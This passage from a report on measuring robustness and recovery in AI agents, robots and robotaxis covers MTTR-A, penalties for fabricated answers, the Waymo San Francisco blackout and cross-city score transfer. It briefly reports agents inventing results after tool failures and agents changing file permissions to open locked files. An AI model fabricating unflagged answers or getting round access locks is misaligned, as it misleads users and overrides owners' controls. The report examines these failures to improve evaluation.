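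None of these tests measures how long an agent takes to recover. Gupta comes closest by counting extra tool calls, which averaged 1.2 per fault for ReAct and 1.8 for Reflexion. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts mean time to recovery, a standard measure from computer maintenance, to groups of cooperating agents. In these groups, the programs may all keep running while their reasoning goes wrong, for example because two agents are working from different versions of a plan.

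For each agent, the measure is the average of t_r − t_f, where t_f is the time of the fault and t_r is the time when the agents are working coherently again. The value for the group is the average over its agents. Or also recommends the median, because a few recoveries that wait for human approval can dominate the average. A further ratio compares recovery with the average time between faults:

NRR = 1 − (mean time to recovery / mean time between faults)

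If a group recovers in 6 seconds and runs for 60 seconds between faults, the ratio is 0.90. The share of time it spends working is 60 / 66, or 0.91. A proof by Or shows that, under certain assumptions, the ratio never exceeds this share, so it is a cautious estimate, but it becomes a poor one when recovery is slow. If recovery takes 90 seconds, the ratio is −0.5, although the group still works 40 per cent of the time.

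It is unclear when the measurement of recovery time starts. Or's paper defines t_f as the moment when the system detects the fault, but then divides the recovery time into detecting the fault, choosing a response and carrying it out. If measurement starts at detection, the detection time is always zero, and a group of agents that goes astray for an hour before anyone notices gets the same score as one that notices immediately. A fault that nobody detects is left out of the average. The agent that added up half a sales table would have no recovery time, because its software detected no fault. Or's tests used 200 runs with simulated faults, where the experimenter knows when each fault began. In normal use, someone would have to find that out afterwards.

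### Credit for honest and fabricated answers

Performance scores can also fail to show how an agent behaved. In one run by Iannillo and colleagues, the map tool failed, and the agent told the user so and offered to try another approach. The run scored 0 on every scale, the same as a run that crashed. In another run, an agent with a unit-conversion tool never used it and calculated everything from memory, yet scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

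Iannillo and colleagues recognise this problem and offer a stricter measure, which counts an answer only if the agent's tool use scores at least 2 out of 10. This rule raises the measured loss under faults from 58 to 63 per cent. But the same judge scores tool use, and it gave 9.8 to an agent that had lost access to a conference database and listed conferences from memory.

The grading schemes of Kaynar and colleagues and of ToolMaze each treat at least two very different outcomes as equal. Kaynar and colleagues separate fabrication from honest failure, but they count an agent that produces no answer as honest. ToolMaze goes further and passes an agent that stops after a permanent fault, so an agent that always stopped would pass every permanent-fault test.

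In the sales table example, one agent might report "$32,000, from the half of the rows I could read" and another "total revenue: $32,000". A score based on the number alone would treat them equally. But the user can see from the first answer what is missing, while the second may end up in the company's accounts. Any measure that counts finished tasks would record no loss for the second agent, and its performance curve would stay flat.

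One remedy is to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an honest failure and −c for a fabrication. Answering then raises an agent's expected score only if its probability of being right, q, is greater than c / (1 + c). With no penalty, guessing raises the expected score whenever the agent has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 1, the agent should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure, and with a penalty of 4, only if it is more than 80 per cent sure. The table applies this scoring rule to the results of Kaynar and colleagues, in points per 100 runs.

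| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 45.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 43.9 | −13.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0 | 14.3 | −41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9 | −7.0 | −84.7 |

Without a penalty, the two best models are five points apart. With a penalty of 4, only DeepSeek scores above 0, which is what an agent would score if it reported a failure on every request. The right penalty depends on the use, since an invented laboratory result could harm a patient but an invented restaurant recommendation would do little harm.

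An honest partial answer should score between 0 and 1, depending on how useful the finished part is. Half of a customer list may earn half the credit, but a total from half a sales table may earn almost none. The agent should earn this credit only if it correctly states what is missing. An answer that seems complete because the agent made up the missing part should score below no answer at all, even if much of it is right, because the user can't tell which parts to trust.

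An agent that honestly reports a failure should not automatically get full marks. If a tool is unavailable and there is no other way to do the task, an accurate report is the best possible result and deserves full marks. If there is another way, as in all 30 tasks of Kaynar and colleagues, an agent that only reports the failure has given up too early. Testers therefore need to know, for each fault, whether the task was still possible.

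The tester also has to decide which ways of recovering are allowed. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions of files they could not open, DeepSeek's success on those tasks rose from 9.7 to 81.9 per cent. The researchers count this as recovery, but on a company's computer, someone may have locked the file to keep the agent out.

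## What failures of deployed vehicles and drones show

When a system fails in public use, nobody has chosen the fault or prepared a reference run for comparison. These failures can reveal problems that no tester thought of, but the records come from companies with a reputation to protect and from emergency crews who were busy with more urgent work. One failure that was better documented than most happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had gone out.

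### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, describe what followed. Waymo (2026), filed on 30 January, gives the company's account. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed two weeks later, gives the city's response and draws on fire, transit and emergency call records. Some gaps are filled by the mayor's text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive, which the San Francisco Chronicle obtained and whose report Mass Transit carries as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The table uses Mission Local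 (2025) for the return of service.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark traffic lights | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells reporters that it is still serving the city | Mass Transit |
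| 5 pm | Requests for remote help rise well above the usual number | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts that a car is blocking a fire engine | Mass Transit |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6–8 pm | Reports of stalled cars reach their peak | SFMTA |
| 8:24 pm | The co-chief executive texts that all the reported locations are clear | Mass Transit |
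| Sunday afternoon | Waymo says its fleet is back on the roads | Mission Local |

The two filings give different start times for the trouble. Waymo says that its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first hours, and that the requests began to pile up at about 5 pm. The city's first recorded obstruction was more than two and a half hours earlier. Both accounts may be right, since the fire department didn't record why the car involved had stopped.

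Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the city's transport authority, SFCTA, both report these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, which is more than Waymo had in the city. The Voice of San Francisco correctly distinguished stops from cars.

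More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. A Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two. The city's records show that first responders moved cars in at least four incidents, and SFMTA thinks this is a serious undercount.

### One queue for the whole fleet

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. If its software is uncertain, the car requests confirmation that it may proceed from a remote assistant, a person in a call centre, and waits for the answer. The car still drives itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that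 Saturday.

At a San Francisco city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that about 70 people are available to help its cars at any given time (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). Its nationwide fleet has about 3,000 cars, so there is about one person for every 43 cars. That can be enough when cars need help at different times and in different cities.

A queue like this builds up once requests arrive faster than the assistants can answer them. If each answer takes one minute and all 70 assistants are free to help San Francisco, they can answer 70 requests a minute. Hardly any car waits when 60 requests arrive each minute, but at 100 the queue grows by 30 every minute. After ten minutes 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait more than four minutes. Waymo hasn't published how many requests came in or how long each took, but the timeline fits this pattern, with little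 trouble for hours and then a rapid decline. In Woods's terms, the system was approaching saturation during the afternoon, and a performance curve based on completed rides would not have shown it.

A stalled car can also cause others to stall. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistants handle each car separately.

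The telephone line that emergency services used to report stalled cars was overloaded on the same evening as the channel for helping those cars. Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers called the line 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the volume of requests, while CBS News attributes them to a mobile network failure that cut the cars off from their base. The remedy depends on the cause, because extra assistants would shorten a queue but couldn't reach a car with no signal. The published records don't show how much each problem contributed.

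William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them cross without the extra check. Whether he is right depends on how often an assistant told a car not to go, which nobody outside the company knows. If the assistants approved every request, the check blocked streets for hours and prevented nothing. If they refused one request in 50, removing the check would have sent 20 cars into junctions at the wrong moment for every thousand requests.

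### A safe stop that blocks a street

Driverless cars need a plan for trips they can't or shouldn't finish, since nobody is at the wheel to take over. The goal of the plan is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. SAE International, an engineering body whose vocabulary is standard in the industry, calls this state the minimal risk condition. Depending on the fault, the car may reach it by driving back to a depot, pulling over, or stopping in its lane.

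This is graceful degradation by design. The car abandons the trip to keep its passengers safe, just as the drone gives up control of its heading to stay in the air. But the definition concerns the risk of a crash, and a car stopped in a junction may be at low risk of a crash while blocking an ambulance.

Most of the cars at the dark junctions had paused mid-trip and were waiting for permission to continue, so they had not, strictly, reached a minimal risk condition. A car that had abandoned its trip would have looked the same to the ambulance crew. The fleet came closer to a minimal risk condition after 5:55 pm, when Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back in waves.

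Transport Topics reports that a car carrying a passenger, Michele Riva, coped well in quieter streets, then stopped without notice in front of a busy junction with dead traffic lights, one minute from his destination. He stayed inside for a couple of minutes to see what would happen. If he had got out and walked, he would have lost a few minutes, however long the car stood there.

The passenger, the company and the city would therefore each draw a different performance curve.

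| Observer | Performance measure | Loss begins | Loss ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Progress towards the destination | When the car stops | On arrival, perhaps on foot |
| Waymo | Rides completed | By about 5 pm | Sunday afternoon |
| City | Streets free of stalled robotaxis | By 2:20 pm | Some time after the peak at 6–8 pm |

These interests conflicted when Waymo decided how to stop. It suspended new rides but let passengers finish the trips they had started. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response, told the March hearing that this was its protocol. Letting trips finish was good for the passengers, but it kept cars on streets that the city wanted to clear. The suspension was meant to free the streets, and it reduced the number of rides to zero. A tester who scored only completed rides would count the suspension as the evening's largest loss, even though it was the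 most helpful decision made that evening.

### How much of the curve the records allow

The power company's own performance curve is easy to sketch because the measure is obvious, the baseline is every customer connected, and the company published counts during the outage. About 130,000 customers lost electricity, and roughly 21,000 were still without it on Sunday morning, according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025). By Monday the number was 3,800, and the company expected to reconnect them by 6 am on Tuesday, according to California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

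Nothing comparable exists for the robotaxis.

| Quantity | What the records give | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of loss | 1,593 long stops by 829 cars in 11 hours | How many cars stood still at the same time |
| Recovery time of the streets | Reports peaked at 6–8 pm | When the last car left the road |
| Recovery time of the ride service | 18 to 24 hours after the suspension | The exact hour, and the areas still excluded |
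| Accumulated loss | At least 53 hours of standing cars | The length of each stop, and the number on a normal day |

The figure of 53 hours is 1,593 stops multiplied by the two-minute minimum, so it is a poor estimate of the real total. If the average stop lasted ten minutes, the cars stood still for 266 hours. The loss due to the power cut could also be less than 53 hours, because Waymo points out that its count includes ordinary delays such as a congested merge. Subtracting the count for the previous Saturday would remove most of those delays. Waymo has that count or could produce it, but the filing doesn't include it.

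The range for the ride service is wide because "Sunday afternoon" could mean any time from noon to 6 pm, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports only that normal service had resumed by Sunday evening. Kantert and colleagues' scheme assesses whether a system recovers while the disturbance lasts. The fleet would get little credit under it, because Waymo's service returned as the electricity did and excluded areas that still had no power.

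The city's figures offer a rough baseline. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports rose sevenfold, but the number of stalled cars may not have risen by the same factor. A quarter of the reports mention more than one car, and many stalls probably went unreported because transit staff put running the service ahead of filing reports. Reports also lag behind events, since a car that stalls at 5:30 may not bother anyone enough to call until 6:15. This could partly explain why the peak in reports came after Waymo had suspended its service.

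The figures for individual delays are more reliable. Besides the ambulance delay, one transit vehicle was held up for 41 minutes behind a stalled car. Seven of the 42 incidents involved blocked transit vehicles. These delays are the worst cases that someone happened to document, so averaging them would not give a typical delay.

It is also hard to separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the power cut. Emergency calls were 43 per cent higher than on an average day and calls to the fire department were 58 per cent higher, mostly for reasons such as people trapped in lifts. The streets would have been jammed even without Waymo's cars. A fair comparison would need the same power cut with human drivers in place of the robotaxis, and nobody counted how many human drivers got stuck.

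Waymo controls most of the missing data. At a conference with regulators on 9 January 2026, its representative declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline and cited trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company disclosed the totals three weeks later but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future. In March it still declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic, SFCTA reports. The city therefore can't check whether the long stops were near fire stations or hospitals, which would matter more to it than the total.

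### Many machines failing together

Suppose each of the 829 cars had a one per cent chance of being stuck at any moment, independently of the others. About eight would be stuck at once, and more than 20 would be very rare. A roadside crew could plan for that. A power cut breaks the assumption of independence because every car meets dark signals on the same evening and requests help from the same people. The shared power supply had the same effect on the two processors in the earlier example. Laboratory tests with one damaged robot can't reveal this kind of failure.

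In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that after a company responds poorly to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that it can handle an earthquake. San Francisco similarly asks for emergency plans that become more demanding as a fleet grows.

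By the end of January, Waymo had made two software changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, so staff can react sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Both changes seem sensible because they take effect before the queue fills up. But Waymo has now prepared for blackouts, so even if the fleet handles the next one well, we will learn little about how it would handle other kinds of faults.

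The telephone line had already failed during another emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text, according to SFMTA. A state law passed in 2024 and new rules from the Department of Motor Vehicles now require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. The rules also let officials declare an emergency area off limits to driverless cars, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*. These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

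Three days later the fleet failed in a new way. After the Fourth of July fireworks, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of battery and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026). *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that they blocked traffic for hours.

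Some of the fleet's cars ran short of charge in July, a different problem from December's shortage of human attention. A car in a traffic jam performs no worse than the cars around it until its battery is empty, and then it can't move even after the jam clears, so an outside observer who measured only speed would see no warning. The December changes could hardly have helped, because they deal with dark traffic lights. No published count shows how many cars stopped in July or for how long, so nobody can say whether the July failure was larger than December's. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic chaos* (2026) reports that the mayor asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies.

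### Lost satellite navigation

Drones and ships both depend on navigation satellites for their positions. The satellite signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, so a transmitter can jam them over a wide area, drowning them out for every receiver in range at once. Spoofing means broadcasting false signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position.

Jamming is usually the easier fault to handle, because the receiver reports that it has no position. The drone can then hover using its cameras, or land. Landing is the drone's version of a car's minimal risk condition and has the same weakness, since the nearest place to land may be a motorway. Flying back to the launch point, a standard response to other faults, may not work because the drone needs its position to find the way.

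Spoofing resembles the incomplete sales table in the tests of software agents. The drone continues at full speed, and its log records no loss because its computed position stays on the planned route. Only an independent measurement, such as radar or a camera that recognises landmarks, reveals the error.

Investigations at sea have the same problem. In May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea, and maritime analysts blamed interference with its satellite positioning. The ship had a human crew, so the case doesn't test autonomy, but it does show a problem with the evidence. Outsiders usually reconstruct such events from the positions that ships broadcast, which come from the same receivers that the interference affects. If those positions are corrupted, a performance curve drawn from them will be wrong even when the log is complete.

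### Counts of human takeovers

For years, the best-known public statistic on self-driving cars was California's count of disengagements. Companies testing these cars on public roads had to report each year how many miles they had driven and how often the software or a test driver had ended automated driving because of a failure or a safety concern. Newspapers ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

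The number of takeovers per mile measures neither loss nor recovery. When a test driver takes the wheel, nobody finds out what the car would have done next, so a takeover that prevented a fatal crash counts the same as one that prevented nothing. The count doesn't show how far performance fell or for how long, and the takeover leaves the car no chance to recover by itself. The rate also depends on how nervous the driver is and where the company tests. It isn't adjusted for operational design domain, so a system with ten takeovers in 10,000 miles of city centre may be better than a system with one in 10,000 miles of empty motorway.

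Little of the December failure would have appeared in these reports, because they cover testing and most of the cars that stopped were part of a commercial service. More importantly, a car that waits for a remote assistant has not disengaged, since its software is still in control. It could block a junction for 50 minutes without adding a disengagement to its record.

Waymo counted stops under a newer definition, which the Public Utilities Commission adopted in 2024. A stop counts if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car can't proceed without outside help. This is closer to a measure of lost function, but it still counts stops without adding up how long they last. Ten three-minute stops count ten times as much as one 50-minute stop, although they total only 30 minutes. Stops shorter than 120 seconds don't count, although a car that hesitates for 90 seconds at a busy junction can hold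 up a whole street. Waymo adds that only an expert review of each stop can show whether the car needed help.

The Department of Motor Vehicles now also requires companies, depending on their permit, to report system failures that affect driving and cases in which a vehicle becomes immobilised, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). To turn such reports into performance curves, an outsider would need the start time, end time and location of every stop, along with the same data for an ordinary day.

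San Francisco has asked the California Public Utilities Commission to make the number, duration and location of stops public. The commission's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (September 2026) deals with matters such as permits, exemptions and airports, and leaves the proceeding open.

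## Why a score holds only for one task and one place

The remote checks that held up Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut had worked in smaller outages. A score from one of those outages could have been accurate and still given the city no warning. Scores for robustness and resilience generally have this problem, because they depend on much more than the system:

score = f(system, performance measure, disruptions, surroundings, baseline, window)

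Here "disruptions" includes their severity and how often each kind occurs. A claim that robot A is more robust than robot B depends on the last five terms, which are often left unstated. Changing any one of them can reverse the ranking. In the simulated sensor network, for instance, the routing method that delivered the most packets also used the most energy.

The mix of disruptions can reverse a ranking even if both robots behave exactly as before. Suppose robot A loses 10 per cent of its output in rain and 60 per cent when satellite navigation fails. Robot B loses 30 per cent in rain and 20 per cent without navigation. If a share p of the disrupted hours is rain and the rest are navigation failures, the average losses in per cent are

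A: 10p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 50p

B: 30p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 10p

| Rain as a share of disrupted hours | Average loss of A | Average loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten | 15% | 29% |
| Two in three | 27% | 27% |
| Half | 35% | 25% |
| One in ten | 55% | 21% |

Robot A is the better choice where rain makes up more than two thirds of the disrupted hours, and robot B is better everywhere else. The ranking can reverse because each robot loses less than the other under one of the disruptions. If A lost less than B both in rain and without navigation, A would be the better choice for any mix of the two.

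These averages cover only the disrupted hours. In a city where disruptions fill 40 per cent of the year, A loses 6 per cent of its annual output if its average loss is 15 per cent. It loses less than 3 per cent in a city where disruptions fill 5 per cent of the year, even though its average loss there is 55 per cent. The averages also can't be used to predict what happens when rain and a navigation failure coincide. If B switches to cameras when satellite navigation fails, and rain blurs the lenses, B may stop altogether.

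### Task and place

The task determines what counts as function. In rain, A delivers nine parcels for every ten it would normally deliver, and B delivers seven. But if a third of A's parcels arrive soaked and all of B's arrive dry, only six of A's nine arrive dry. A customer who sends books should choose B, while one who sends plastic pipes can choose A.

The place determines both which disruptions occur and how far away help is. Suppose robot C frees itself in one minute from four stalls out of five and needs a person for the fifth, while robot D always frees itself but takes five minutes. On a campus with a technician ten minutes away, C is stuck for an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 minutes, so it recovers faster than D. In a quarry three hours from the nearest technician, C's average is 36.8 minutes. D recovers faster on average wherever help takes more than 21 minutes to arrive.

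Vacuum tubes' record in home radios was a poor guide to their performance on US Navy ships in the Second World War. *Adding Resilience to Naval Systems for Mission Success* (Allensworth and Schuster, 2019) describes the case. Home radios contained about four to ten tubes, and owners replaced burnt-out ones themselves, so nobody saw much need for a science of reliability. Military equipment used far more tubes in harsher conditions. By one postwar estimate, half of the electronic equipment on ships was out of order at any given time.

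The place also determines whether stopping is a safe fallback, as the blocked streets in San Francisco showed. If a tester counts a delivery robot's stop on a wide pavement as a safe outcome, that score doesn't apply on a level crossing.

### The same driving software in different cities

Studies that cover several cities or sites mostly measure ordinary performance, without injecting a fault. They can still show how well a score transfers, because moving to a new city is a disruption for software trained elsewhere. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports such a test of SparseDrive, a program that plans a car's path from camera images. The researchers trained it only on drives recorded in Boston and tested it on recordings from three districts of Singapore, first as trained and then with a method that adjusts it during use.

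| Place | Path error | After adjustment | Collision rate | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The path error roughly doubled in Singapore, where people also drive on the other side of the road. The collision rate was 10 to 51 times as high as in Boston, but these factors are unreliable because the Boston rate is so small. That rate is printed as 0.01, which could be rounded from anything between 0.005 and 0.015, so the factor for Holland Village could be as low as 34 or as high as 102.

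A single score for Singapore would hide large differences within the city. The path errors in One-North and Queenstown are almost equal, but the collision rate in One-North is 4.5 times that in Queenstown. Recovery also varied, as the adjustment closed 36 per cent of the gap in path error between Boston and One-North but only 10 per cent of the gap between Boston and Holland Village.

The choice of test scenes can also reverse a ranking of driving programs, as figures in *RoCA* (2025) show. On a full set of test recordings, AD-MLP had a lower collision rate than UniAD, 0.28 per cent against 0.45. On a targeted subset, AD-MLP's rate was 1.40 per cent against UniAD's 0.47, a weakness that was not visible in its overall rate.

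*CityGen* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for moving driving software between cities, lists several reasons why performance drops, including differences in appearance, such as light and architecture, and in road layout and local driving habits. The same score can also mean different things in different cities. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts software from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh, and warns against directly comparing its scores for realistic driving across cities.

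Waymo's robotaxis provide crash data from real streets. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared their rate of police-reportable crashes with that of human drivers in the same cities. The results appear in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Waymo's safety page compares crashes that caused any injury with a human benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) uses no human baseline and divides the crashes Waymo reported to the federal regulator by estimated miles.

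| City | IIHS, police-reportable crashes | Waymo, crashes with any injury | Jang, crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 72% lower | 2.90 |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower | 6.98 |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 62% lower | 7.23 |
| Austin | 4% higher | 79% lower | 10.15 |

San Francisco is Waymo's best city in the company's own study but third of four in the IIHS study. Both results can be right, because the studies counted different crashes, used different human benchmarks and covered different periods. The IIHS figure for Austin is weak evidence, because the whole study includes only 64 crashes in driverless operation and few of the miles were in Austin.

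Jang's rates depend heavily on the mileage used as the denominator. Waymo's published totals don't cover the exact study period, June 2025 to April 2026, so Jang divided an estimated 116 million miles among the cities according to their shares of all miles driven up to December 2025. But Waymo's totals for June 2026 imply that Austin's share rose from 6 per cent up to December to 11 per cent over the next six months. With the shares from those six months, Austin's rate falls from 10.15 to about 5.7, Phoenix's rises from 2.90 to about 4.5, and San Francisco has the highest rate instead of Austin. The true values for the study period probably lie in between.

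Jang also tested how well three cities predict the fourth. Phoenix would have had about 345 crashes at the combined rate of the other three, but it had 134. Models that gave each city its own rate did much better than a model with a single rate. One of these models also assumed that cities with similar roads, traffic and pedestrians have similar crash rates, but with only four cities it had no clear advantage. Jang estimates that detecting an advantage reliably would take about twelve cities.

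For Boston, where Waymo's crash rate was unknown, this version predicted 1.2 crashes per million miles, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.14 to 8.3. The top of that range is nearly 60 times the bottom, even though Boston is rated very similar to San Francisco under this method. An insurer could hardly set a price from so wide a range, but it summarises what can be inferred about a fifth city from data on four others more fairly than a single number would.

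### The same robot software on different robots and sites

In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five policies, which are programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained each policy on the same 100 demonstrations per task, then gave it 25 trials on each of five tasks per robot. The robots were the SO-101 (a cheap single arm), the Franka (a research arm), the YAM (a pair of arms) and the G1 (a humanoid). No policy completed any task on the humanoid, so the last column gives the average share of a task's requirements that each policy met.

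| Policy | SO-101, success | Franka, success | YAM, success | G1, progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82% | 42% | 20% | 23% |
| π0.5 | 78% | 84% | 94% | 16% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59% | 54% | 50% | 20% |
| G0.5 | 40% | 16% | 75% | 13% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 37% | 41% | 30% | 23% |

GR00T is the best policy on the SO-101 and the worst on the YAM. Nguyen and colleagues measure the agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all rankings are identical, and get 0.24. Four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average, so this is no more agreement than chance, although they call it weak agreement. Without the humanoid, on which every policy failed, W is 0.51, compared with 0.33 expected by chance. These figures are rough because there are so few policies and robots. Each robot also had its own tasks, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the robot and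 how much to the tasks.

Results for single tasks on one real robot, the Franka, show the effect of the task more clearly, and they follow the same pattern as robots A and B. LingBot opened a drawer in every trial but never put a marker in a holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker in 88 per cent of trials. For a customer whose work consisted only of these two tasks, LingBot would succeed more often if drawers made up more than 47 per cent of the work, and MolmoAct2 otherwise.

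Nguyen and colleagues also ran 5,699 comparisons without training the systems on the specific tasks, at 124 sites that included offices, homes, food courts and factories. To see whether the ranking depended on the sites, they repeatedly split the sites into two random halves and ranked the systems separately in each. On the Franka and the YAM, the two rankings put about 85 per cent of pairs of systems in the same order. On the SO-101 the figure was 59 per cent, only slightly above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

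So a ranking can transfer from one large group of sites to another, at least on some robots. But each half averages over dozens of places, which removes most of their peculiarities, so this doesn't show that a result in one office predicts the result in one factory. These rankings also didn't predict the order after training on specific tasks. On the Franka, π0.5 ranked last of the five policies before such training and first after it.

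### Describing the conditions

For automated vehicles, engineers usually record the conditions behind a score as an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the makers designed the vehicle to work. It may include types of road, speeds, areas, weather and time of day. A score from inside the domain is no evidence about performance outside it, so tests done only in dry weather don't show how the vehicle performs in snow.

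The domain limits the conditions but usually doesn't specify how often each one occurs. Rain and navigation failures could both lie inside the domain of robots A and B, and the robots' ranking would still depend on how often each condition occurred. Makers can also improve a score by shrinking the domain. If the makers of B excluded rain, its average loss would fall to 20 per cent everywhere, even in the rainy city, where it would now be parked for nine in ten disrupted hours. A score should therefore come with the share of time the system was unavailable because conditions were outside its domain.

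The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsored a broader scheme for robots and other unmanned vehicles. Huang, Messina and colleagues (2004), in *Autonomy Measures for Robots*, explain that a general may want a single number from 1 to 10, while test engineers need to know the types of environment and mission. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, describe a system's capability on three axes:

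- **Mission complexity** covers the number and type of subtasks, the cooperation they need, and how much planning the system has to do during the mission.
- **Environmental complexity** covers terrain, weather, obstacles, radio interference and how quickly conditions change. One proposed measure divides the number of moves available to the robot by the number that would work. It is 1 in an open field and grows as the way through gets harder to find.
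- **Human independence** covers how much of the mission the system plans itself, and what share of the time a person has to intervene.

The scheme measures autonomy, not loss or recovery, but its axes can record the conditions of a fault test. A robot that keeps 80 per cent of its function on a simple mission in an open field, with an operator watching, has shown less robustness than one that keeps 80 per cent alone in a collapsed building.

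To score a mission, an evaluator breaks it into subtasks, scores each one and averages the results into an overall score. In Huang and colleagues' example, a subtask scores 6 with a weight of 1 and 8 with a weight of 1.2, and they calculate (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. Because they divide by the number of scores instead of the sum of the weights, two perfect scores of 10 would give 11. The framework leaves open how weights should add up, and evaluators have to settle that before they compare totals.

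Huang and colleagues themselves consider it over-simplified to reduce the axes to one number. Scores of (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6) all add up to 15 but describe very different systems. They also point out that an average can be the wrong summary. A vehicle that perceives its surroundings poorly can't carry out complex tactics, however good its planning software is, so the lower of the two scores should count. The difficulty of an environment also depends partly on the vehicle, since a large one crosses a wide ditch more easily than a small one but has more trouble with a narrow bridge.

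Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, object that the NIST scheme characterises neither tasks nor environments and that its metrics lack the quantitative meaning needed for mathematical analysis. The first part is too harsh, since the scheme lists dozens of attributes of both, but it does leave many of the scales undefined. Gyagenda and Roth start from the task instead. They list the capabilities that the task requires, such as following a lane, and set a standard of precision and speed for each in the place where the system will work. The reliability of a capability is then

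reliability = (allowed variance of the error) / (actual variance of the error)

and it is 0 if the actual variance exceeds the allowed one. Suppose a car keeps to its lane with a typical error of 10 per cent of the lane's width. If the standard allows a typical error of 20 per cent, the score is 20² / 10² = 4. If it allows 4 per cent, the score is 0. The car and the road are the same in both cases, so the score is meaningful only together with the standard. The sudden drop to 0 also makes this formula unsuitable for measuring graceful degradation, because a car that just misses the standard scores the same as one that leaves the road.

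### When a comparison is fair

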